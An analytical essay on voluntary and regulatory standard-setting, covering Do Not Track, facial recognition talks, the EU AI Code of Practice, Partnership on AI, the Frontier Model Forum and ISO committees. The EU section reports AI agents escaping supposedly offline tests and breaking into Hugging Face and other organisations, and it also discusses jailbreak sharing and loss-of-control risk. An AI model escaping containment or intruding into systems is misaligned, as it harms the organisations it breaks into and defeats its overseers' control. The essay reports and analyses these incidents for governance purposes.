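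The other penalties may matter more. Filson, an outdoor clothing retailer, must stop sharing data with advertising companies until it certifies that it complies. According to Legal 500's *Hertz Pays $1.55 Million For Ignoring Opt-Out Signals* (2026), Hertz must test its opt-outs every quarter for three years and publish how many opt-out requests arrive by signal. Outsiders can check compliance fairly easily by sending the signal and watching how a site responds.

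In one such check in March 2026, the research company webXray tested thousands of popular sites in California and found that 55% still set advertising cookies after receiving the signal, according to TechRadar's *'Stop selling or sharing my personal information'* (2026). Google's advertising services did so 86% of the time. These figures could overstate the violations, because a cookie doesn't prove that a company sold or shared personal information. But some of the other 45% may never set advertising cookies, so the law can't be credited for all of their compliance.

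Legal requirements to honour such signals are also spreading. *Show Me That You've Opted Me Out* (Pringle, 2026) lists 11 states that impose them on businesses. Even the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group that took part in the W3C talks, closed its cookie-based and email opt-out tools in September 2025. It now sends people to its own browser extension for Global Privacy Control, according to Mondaq's *NAI Opt-Out Tool Sunset And CPPA GPC Receipt Confirmation*.

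Browser makers were slower to support the signal. When California passed its Opt Me Out Act in October 2025, Chrome, Safari and Edge still had no built-in setting for it, according to Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs first-in-the-nation privacy bill into law*. The Act requires browsers to offer one from 1 January 2027. It also protects browser makers from liability if a website ignores the signal, IAPP reports.

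Chrome's engineers began work on the setting early in 2026, and by October Google was testing it in an experimental version of the browser. Microsoft, which had once switched on Do Not Track for everyone, had just begun to offer the new signal to Edge users in the United States, according to CHIP's *Lepiej późno niż wcale?* (2026). Firefox and Brave had supported it for years. The timing strongly suggests that Google and Microsoft acted because of the legal deadline.

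### Facial recognition and the stranger on the street

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, opened talks on facial recognition in February 2014. According to the law firm Mintz (2015), it wanted a voluntary code of conduct that would bind the companies that adopted it. NTIA itself had no power to impose a code or punish anyone for breaking it.

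The talks broke down over consent. Privacy groups wanted companies to get people's permission before using facial recognition on them in many situations. They raised the extreme case of a company identifying people by name as they walk down a public street, when those people have never heard of the company. According to the groups' joint statement (EFF, 2015), industry representatives would not agree to require consent even in this case, or in any other concrete case. Advocates from nine organisations left on 16 June 2015, after 16 months of talks.

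Companies in Illinois and Texas already needed consent. According to The Intercept (2015), Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, one of the nine, calculated that these laws covered one American in eight. CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* reports that he also said most leading companies turned facial recognition on only for customers who chose it. He thought the trade associations were defending a weaker position than the companies they represented. His account resembles Manzini's finding that the firm most hostile to controls tends to determine the terms of a voluntary agreement, but Bedoya was not a neutral witness.

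An industry group quoted in AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015) said that everyone wanted people to feel confident about their privacy online. It still thought the participants could agree on openness, notice, data security and control over sharing information with outsiders. Those protections would have helped somewhat, and a strict consent rule has a practical problem, because a camera may have to scan a face to find out whether that person has agreed. But notice doesn't help a stranger who can't avoid the street, and control over sharing doesn't limit how the company that identified the person uses the information itself.

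The remaining participants agreed on recommendations in June 2016. According to the National Law Review, the recommendations excluded law enforcement, security and other government uses, as well as analysis that doesn't identify anyone. Eight signatories, most of them consumer and privacy groups, said the text offered businesses "scant guidance" and individuals "no real protection", according to U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016).

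There is little sign that the recommendations changed what companies did. No company had to adopt them, and few participants had adopted the code for mobile apps that earlier NTIA talks produced in 2013. Illinois and Texas had already given their residents the right to refuse, but the recommendations did not extend that right to people elsewhere.

### Why the talks failed

The biggest reason the talks failed was the lack of a regulatory threat. Kaminski (2016) argues in *When the Default Is No Penalty* that the NTIA talks struggled because there was so little federal privacy law and enforcement. A company lost nothing if the talks failed, but adopting a code could expose it to penalties that its competitors avoided. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America also said, in her *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (Grant, 2015), that companies had no incentive to accept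 limits on their current or future practices.

Global Privacy Control supports this explanation, because many of the same companies now have to respond to a similar signal even though they face a similar loss of revenue. The comparison is imperfect because California's law requires less than Swire's draft did, restricting the sale and sharing of data rather than every use of it. It also shows what an existing law can achieve, not what the threat of one would have achieved in 2012.

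The money at stake helps explain why advertisers resisted Do Not Track, particularly after Microsoft's decision. Many news sites also depend on advertising, so they would have lost money too. But money is a weaker explanation for the failure of the facial recognition talks. If Bedoya was right that leading companies already asked for consent, a consent rule would have cost them little at the time. Their associations may have been protecting products the companies hoped to sell later.

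Advocates also blamed open membership. W3C's group had 99 participants from 42 organisations in early 2014. Large companies paid more than $68,000 to take part and large nonprofits paid $7,900, though a few invited experts paid nothing. The DAA, its member associations and some of those associations' members all attended. Mayer thought the advertisers had packed the group to block decisions they disliked rather than to win votes. The group held 105 conference calls, most lasting 90 minutes. Industry lawyers were paid to attend, but many advocates were not.

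Delay helped companies that were already tracking people, but the industry was not united. Some advertising technology firms complained, and AdExchanger argued, that the standard would stop them from collecting data while sparing giants such as Google and Facebook. That gave them a reason to oppose it even if they accepted the case for more privacy.

The rules for making decisions were also poor. W3C works by consensus, but participants didn't know whose agreement counted. At an early workshop, people hummed to show which definition of tracking they wanted to start from, and were fairly evenly divided. Later they voted "+1" or "−1" online, and the chairs had no clear authority to settle a dispute. Berin Szoka, who ran the think tank TechFreedom, told the NTIA that he had raised similar questions about voting in its talks. Clearer rules would probably have shown sooner that the two sides couldn't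 agree, but would not have given advertisers a reason to accept Swire's draft.

Neither set of talks met many of the conditions for a demanding standard. Do Not Track had broad support from browser makers, but the advertisers who had to honour it gained little from agreeing, and no independent body would have checked them. The Digital Advertising Alliance's early promise to enforce the signal through its own code of conduct might have created a penalty for ignoring it. In the facial recognition talks, privacy groups took part but had no leverage, and companies could ignore the text without penalty.

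### Whose exit matters

A walkout has force only if the remaining parties need the group that left. Advertisers had to change their systems for Do Not Track to work, so the DAA's exit left W3C with a standard that few companies would follow. In the facial recognition talks, the other participants needed nothing from the privacy groups except their approval. Bedoya warned that without those groups it would be an "industry" process, but the remaining participants continued for another year and produced a text.

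Consumer groups had the same experience when they left the window blind committee, and the digital rights group Access Now later left the Partnership on AI. By contrast, state officials in the wood stove talks could threaten to leave and write stricter limits of their own. A campaign group that leaves can usually only hope to persuade a legislature or regulator to act, which may take a long time. California's browser law will take effect more than 13 years after Mayer gave up on the W3C talks.

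## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union passed a law before negotiating the details, whereas the Do Not Track groups negotiated without a law in place. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, imposes duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. The EU then invited developers, campaigners and academics to help work out what those duties mean in practice. The resulting Code of Practice came out in July 2025.

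### What the law requires and what the code adds

Under the Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The most advanced models may pose "systemic risks", meaning harm on a very large scale, so their developers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations.

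The Act doesn't explain how much testing is enough or when a remaining risk is acceptable. The code fills in such details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of the most advanced models, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

Developers must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign the code, which is voluntary. Until European standards committees publish a formal standard, developers can show that they comply by following the code. Those that don't must convince the European Commission, the EU's executive, that they comply in some other adequate way.

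This changes the bargaining problem. In the earlier worked example, a firm that refused a deal faced a 30% chance of a new law. In the EU, the law already applies to firms that refuse the code, and refusing leaves them less sure what will satisfy the regulator. The uncertainty is about enforcement. The Act also let the Commission write common rules itself if the code was late or inadequate.

Signing the code brings some advantages. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code, and warned other developers to expect more requests for information. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

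### How the drafting worked

Almost 430 companies, academics and civil-society groups answered a consultation in late 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). About a thousand participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September. They split into four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, risk reduction, and companies' internal risk governance.

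Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Marta Ziosi, who with Roberts wrote the study of AI standards discussed earlier, was a vice-chair. The chairs issued drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected comments on each. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the chairs did not finish until 10 July.

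Participants never voted on the text. The chairs chose the wording, and on 1 August the Commission and a board of member states judged whether it was adequate. Campaign groups and developers could therefore persuade the chairs but not block them. But developers could refuse to sign, and a code without signatures would have embarrassed the Commission.

The Act gives developers and other groups different roles in drawing up a code. It lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, invite developers "to participate", while civil-society groups, academics and others "may support the process". Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, besides the meetings that everyone could attend.

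### Outside evaluation

One of the main disputes was whether outsiders should test a model before its release. Under the first draft, developers would let independent experts assess risks where appropriate, which left the decision largely to the developers. By the third draft, a developer had to obtain an outside assessment before release unless it qualified for an exception.

The final code keeps that rule, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has been through the full process. It can also proceed without outside evaluators if it looked for qualified ones early, for example through a call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, developers must give a suitable number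 of outside evaluators free access to the model, again with an exception for similarly safe models.

Campaign groups and researchers who test models wanted a firm requirement for outside assessments. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, complained after the third draft that these assessments were burdensome. The resulting provision is a compromise, but the campaigners got more of what they wanted than the industry did.

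The exceptions could still greatly reduce outside evaluation. If a developer releases five models a year and shows that the other four are no riskier than the first, it needs only one round of outside evaluation. That is sensible if the models are similar, but the developer makes the comparison. The developer also chooses the evaluators, much as forest owners choose their auditors, though the code requires the evaluators to be independent and qualified.

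Industry's complaint that requiring outside testing goes beyond the Act has some basis. The Act's article on evaluation doesn't mention outside testers, and its preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing". But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told ECO in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Act itself obliges developers to use external experts. If the Commission holds to that reading, developers that haven't signed the Code will have to accept outside testing too. If a court preferred the narrower reading, a non-signatory could argue that good internal testing is enough.

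### Which risks developers must look for

Every draft required developers of advanced models to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and large-scale manipulation of people. The first two drafts also required them to assess large-scale discrimination, but the third moved it, along with other threats to fundamental rights, to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider.

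Rights groups objected strongly, and several lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen in March 2025, arguing that the draft narrowed a law that Parliament and the member states had already agreed. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process that month because the draft did nothing to protect access to reliable information, and the chairs continued without the group.

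The legal argument for the shorter list was that the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. A small model can also discriminate against job applicants, so discrimination probably isn't specific to the most capable ones. But the same definition includes fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm, which makes it hard to justify leaving risks to those rights entirely to the developer's choice.

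The final text partly reversed this change. Developers must always assess the four listed risks. They must also consider a wider set, including threats to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic for the model. Developers must therefore now consider discrimination, but they can conclude that it needs no further work.

The timing suggests that pressure from rights groups and lawmakers helped. Their effects are hard to separate, but the lawmakers probably had more influence because, unlike the groups, they could hold the Commission to account.

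### Complaints from both sides

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in their investigation *Coded for privileged access* that large technology companies had used their separate workshops to weaken the code. They complained that other participants were often limited to large online meetings, where they typed questions and voted for one another's comments.

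The AI Office had announced the workshops when it first called for participants in 2024, explaining that developers were the code's main addressees and promising to share the minutes with everyone. That is a fair reason to consult developers, because only they know whether a particular test is practical, but it is a weaker reason to exclude everyone else, who would read the minutes too late to challenge a claim about cost.

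Companies complained too. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft code unworkable in February 2025. The US government also urged the Commission to drop the code. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused. The chairs said their drafts balanced clear commitments with flexibility for a technology that was still changing.

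Comparing the code with what developers were already doing is a better test of its balance than whether both sides complained. In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for the third draft's safety measures. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages in documents from at least five companies. This suggests that the code demanded only moderately more than leading developers had already promised. However, a promise in a policy document doesn't prove that the company keeps it, and a company can drop its own policy more easily than a commitment that a regulator monitors.

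The code also made some of these promises more precise. For example, developers must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They must also give the AI Office a report on each new model's risks, normally by the time of release. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, objected that this left the AI Office little time to act before the public could use the model.

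### Who signed

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed, including Amazon and IBM. The biggest developers differed in how they responded.

| Developer | Decision in summer 2025 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral | Signed | None that kept them from signing |
| Google | Signed | Possible delays, conflict with copyright law and exposure of trade secrets |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | Copyright rules it considered overreach, and harm to innovation |
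| Meta | Refused | Legal uncertainty and measures beyond the Act |

Mistral signed soon after its chief executive asked for the pause. A company might prefer no rules but, once they are coming, want to know how to satisfy them. xAI's choice is more surprising, given who pays and who benefits. It accepted the chapter that mainly protects the public and rejected the one that protects authors and publishers, perhaps because copyright claims threatened its business more directly.

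In October 2026 the European Commission's published list of signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. The Commission's help desk for the AI Act says that most of the relevant developers have signed and are implementing the code. The main Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not among the first signatories.

A company gains less by holding out here than in most voluntary schemes, because it must still meet the Act's duties if it offers its models in the EU. This applies to Meta, xAI and Chinese companies. Publishing a model for anyone to download doesn't exempt it from the systemic-risk duties either. Older models are a larger gap, because those on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

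### Settling the details after signing

The companies that signed now meet the AI Office in a signatories' taskforce to discuss how to apply the code. According to Digital Magazin, the AI Office explained at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, that developers should include evidence of how people use a model after release in their assessment of its risks. A developer that tests a model only once would not meet this expectation.

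The same meeting covered marginal-risk clauses, which would let a developer release a riskier model because competitors had already released equally unsafe ones. A developer can reasonably argue that holding back achieves little if a rival has already created the danger, but if every company reasons this way, one careless firm can lower the standard for all of them. The AI Office told signatories that they could use such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. It had not settled how to determine whether a competitor's model is as dangerous.

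That decision could affect safety as much as anything in the published drafts. Civil-society groups could comment on the drafts, but only the signatories and the AI Office sit on the taskforce.

Some of the code's basic terms still need explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* analyses who inside a company should oversee, own, monitor and independently check each risk. It appeared in October 2026, more than a year after the first companies signed.

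### The Commission's powers

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime the AI Office worked with developers informally, which left it dependent on their goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model with strong hacking skills in May 2026. By then, it reports, Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials about its Mythos model without agreeing to give them access.

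Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and order a developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Mondaq adds that the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU in serious cases.

These penalties are serious for a large developer. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, a little more than five times the illustrative cost of its six-week delay. A developer that cared only about money would accept such a delay to avoid a one-in-five chance of the maximum fine, but not to avoid a one-in-twenty chance. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), thinks an order to stop using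 a system could hurt more than a fine.

The chance of a penalty depends partly on how many staff the AI Office has. Agence Europe reported that it had about 140 people, 40 of them working on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reports that it was adding 38 more as enforcement began. The nonprofit Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 for general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The AI Office can also call on a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Under the Act, the panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, so outside experts can also prompt an investigation.

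### The first requests for information

Sources disagree about when the Commission first used its powers. Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date must be closer, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests for information had gone out that week. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen wrote the following weekend, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions.

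The Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft of the models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. If a company ignores a request, Euractiv reports, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

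The safety questions became more urgent over the summer, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's broke into three organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

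The Commission considered the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

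OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the Commission on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their answers. It has not fined anyone under these rules.

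### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The proceedings may depend on whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, a question raised by Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act isn't clear on this. It generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the summer's incidents are exempt.

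The opposing argument is that developers of advanced models must assess systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. On this reading, the Hugging Face breach matters mainly as evidence that OpenAI had misjudged the risk of its own tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a similar explanation.

The second reading fits the purpose of the safety duties better. Loss of control is one of the four risks every developer must assess, so it would be odd to ignore the period when the developer knows least about what its model can do. But the companies have a real case, because an exemption that disappeared whenever a test went wrong would be of little use. If they won, the code would still govern released models but would have much less force at the stage when these accidents happened.

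### Better paperwork and safer models

Developers have clearly done some of what the code asks. They have signed it, held compliance talks with the AI Office, reported incidents and answered questions. Some of this is new, since no developer previously had to report an escaped model to a European regulator. But the Commission's follow-up questions suggest that the reports were incomplete. No outsider has checked whether developers do most of the other things the code asks.

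The Future Society, Pour Demain and others point out in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. The AI Office has the legal power to run its own evaluations, so it mainly lacks people and technical skill.

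Even full compliance with the code would not show that the risk had fallen, because a company can write an excellent risk assessment for a model that later escapes. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, and it did not prevent their accidents. This is only weak evidence against it, since the Commission could not enforce the duties until August and nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the code. If the number of reported incidents rises in 2027, that could mean either worse control or more honest reporting.

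The code would deserve some credit if developers that signed it had fewer serious escapes per test than those that didn't, or if their escapes became less frequent after outside evaluators found a fault. Both comparisons would require developers to report how many tests they run as well as how many go wrong. In its November questions, the Commission asks for the number of incidents but not the number of tests.

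### Who has leverage over developers?

The code meets more of the six conditions on paper than in practice. Regulation is certain because the Act already applies, but enforcement is uncertain. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, and President Trump accuses it of using its technology laws to target American firms. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from the same political group as the Commission's president, has complained that enforcement isn't at the level he would like. A developer might reasonably expect the Commission to hesitate before restricting a leading American model.

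Developers gain from signing the code because they learn from it what the regulator expects. Coverage is good among Western developers, and the Act extends the basic duties to those that refuse to sign. Sanctions are large but untested. Verification is the weakest of the practical conditions, because the code lets developers choose their evaluators and sometimes use none, and the AI Office has not yet published an evaluation of its own.

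Civil-society groups have had influence but almost no leverage of their own. They had access to the drafts, expert allies among the chairs, and support from sympathetic lawmakers, which they used to help keep outside evaluation in the code and partly restore fundamental rights. But they had no vote, and Reporters Without Borders found that leaving had no consequences for the other participants. Each success depended on the chairs, the lawmakers or the Commission agreeing with them.

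They have a somewhat more formal role in the advisory forum that the Act created. In November 2026 its members elected two co-chairs. One of them, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, was elected to represent non-commercial views. The forum can advise the Commission but can't make it open a case.

The rules on complaints favour businesses over the public. Help Net Security reports that the AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover developers' duties for general-purpose models. Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously through a separate tool, and firms that build products on a model have a legal right to complain about its developer. A start-up that builds on OpenAI's models can therefore formally complain that OpenAI has neglected its safety duties, but a patient cannot, even if an OpenAI agent has opened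 their medical records.

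## Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and the formal committees

The EU had a law in force before it published its code, but most other work on frontier AI standards happens in organisations that companies can choose to join and leave. Partnership on AI includes companies, charities and universities, while the Frontier Model Forum admits only developers. In formal standards committees, countries or paying members vote on a text. The main international committee for AI is SC 42, which ISO and IEC run jointly.

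| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum | SC 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 150 companies, charities, universities and others | Six developers | 45 participating countries and 25 observers |
| Who pays | Companies (53% in 2025) and philanthropy (47%) | Member companies | Mostly the participants or their employers |
| Who decides | Staff write the papers; a mixed board sets strategy | A board of members' representatives | One vote per country |
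| Main output | Guidance and progress reports | Technical reports, shared warnings and research grants | International standards |
| Power over members | Almost none | Conditions for joining | None, unless a law or contract requires the standard |

### Companies and campaigners on one board

Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google, IBM and Microsoft gave Partnership on AI its early grants. Its bylaws require equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. The board approves the overall strategy and admits new partners but does not decide what a project concludes, so a company should find it harder to suppress a finding that threatens its profits. Companies also don't specify which project their main contributions should fund. But they supplied more than half of Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*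 (2026), and they can stop paying. Philanthropic money, such as the $500,000 grant that Partnership on AI (2026) announced in May, makes it less dependent on them.

Partnership on AI's main work on frontier models is *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), a set of guidelines it released for public comment shortly before the first international AI safety summit. A developer chooses one of three classes of model and one of four kinds of release, and the guidance lists practices for that combination, separating suggested minimum practices from more ambitious ones. For a narrow model that anyone can download, such as a music generator, the minimum includes publishing a "key ingredient list" that can cover the model's size and training data. It also includes paying the people who label the data more than a local living wage, which a group of developers writing alone might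 well have left out.

The guidance is voluntary, and outsiders would struggle to check whether developers follow much of it. For example, it tells developers to have regular processes for finding new risks, but a developer could meet that requirement with a monthly meeting that finds very little.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year as a partner. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" and that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance, and did not expect the partnership's papers to match that position.

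The complaint about influence is the more serious one. A group that wants to ban a product is unlikely to succeed in a body that includes the product's makers, however well that body works. But the partnership was also supposed to change how companies behave, and Access Now was in a position to see whether it did. Terah Lyons, the partnership's director at the time, replied that the partnership worked closely with companies to adjust their behaviour, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*. Outsiders could not easily check this, because the partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a paper. It had taken some firm positions, including opposing the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. Other rights groups, such as the ACLU and Article 19, are still listed as partners.

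Partnership on AI now puts more effort into recording what companies do. In July 2026 it announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will document their actions and results, and an annual report that will assess this record. The hub will open to the public in spring 2027. The report could put some pressure on companies that broke their promises if it names them. But companies supply the information themselves, and those with the worst records have the least reason to contribute. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft are partners, while Anthropic and xAI are not.

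### Developers on their own

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the forum's *Publications* includes no announcement of a new member since then. The forum's *Membership* requires a company to be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale and to publicly acknowledge that they pose risks to public safety. The company must also publish guidelines for managing those risks, have a review process that could delay or stop a release, and promise at least three years of funding.

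These criteria let the Forum work to a higher standard than an association open to everyone, because a company that denies the risks can't join and argue for weaker practices. They also limit the Forum's coverage. xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members, and the Forum has no power over them.

The Forum's revenue is tiny compared with its members'. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. Split equally among the six members, that $3 million would be $500,000 each, roughly what Anthropic took in every four minutes in the third quarter of 2026. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, had revenue in 2010 that was 33 times the Forum's 2025 figure.

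INPO and the Forum also differ in who sits on the board. INPO relied on chief executives, who could order repairs themselves. The directors listed in the Forum's annual report are mostly heads of policy, public affairs or responsible AI, and few people in those jobs can stop a model by themselves. At its launch the Forum promised an advisory board with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, which describes the current governance, mentions only the executive director and the members' board.

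According to the same description, the Forum does not lobby. It does send comments to government agencies, and it testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. Its role is therefore narrower than that of the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied while writing safety standards. However, several of the Forum's directors handle government policy for their own companies.

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports, on subjects such as testing models for help with biological weapons and using outside assessors. It also manages the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's founders and several philanthropists financed. The fund paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with laboratory photographs. Developers, regulators and academics can all use the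 test. This is a public benefit, since few outsiders could have afforded to build it and a developer has little reason to give one away.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous capabilities. A typical weakness is a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers. The update gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether members share their most embarrassing problems or only routine ones.

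Sharing jailbreaks also needs less outside pressure than other kinds of cooperation. If a jailbreak works on several models, each developer gains from hearing about it early, and the sender loses little by warning the others. A member would find it much harder to tell its rivals that its own model had escaped during a test.

In November 2026 the Forum published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks used in cyberattacks (Tom's Hardware, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). It combines a jailbreak's severity with how easy it is to find and use, so that companies can decide which to fix first. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. Severity depends mainly on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. This makes sense for ranking repairs, but the same jailbreak will score lower as unguarded models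 improve, even if it does just as much damage. The marginal-risk clauses in the EU code raise a similar problem.

### Promises made in Seoul and Paris

Governments have also obtained promises directly from developers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, so the commitments covered a wider range of companies than the Forum did. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks were intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

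There is no penalty for breaking the commitments. In late 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that combined the best parts of all 12 frameworks would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a clear point at which the company would pause development, although the companies had promised something close to both in Seoul.

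The scores are low partly because the criteria demand more than the commitments did. The scores also measure what companies wrote, and a developer with a vague framework might still behave carefully. But eight of the 20 signatories were not among the 12, and publishing a document was the easiest promise to keep.

In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed another pledge, President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, promising ways to shut models down. CeSIA, a French safety group, objected that the pledge lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

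### How a draft becomes a formal standard

A formal standard takes much longer than a pledge. At ISO and IEC, a country usually proposes a project and the participating countries vote on whether to begin. Experts write a draft, the committee comments on it and the experts revise it. All national standards bodies can then vote on the revised draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the experts make technical changes after that, there is a final vote before publication. The process takes 18, 24 or 36 months, according to Roberts and Ziosi.

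A quarter of the votes can block a draft, and abstentions don't count, so active countries have extra power. If all 45 participating countries in SC 42 vote, and no others do, 12 can block a draft. If 15 of them abstain, eight can. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that members from poorer countries often abstain because they can't follow the work closely. The interviewees also said that large technology companies place staff on several national committees, which lets one company influence more than one country's vote.

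In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to support the AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices. It adopts some ISO/IEC standards directly, but others were inadequate for the Act's requirements. The committee missed the European Commission's April 2025 deadline for its standards. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that drafts could skip the final vote if they passed the earlier one, and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

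The delay also weakened the law. Companies argued that they couldn't prepare for duties that nobody had yet explained in detail, and the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were late. A slow committee can therefore delay a law without anyone voting against it. This gives companies that dislike the law a reason not to hurry, although JTC 21 also had a large and difficult job.

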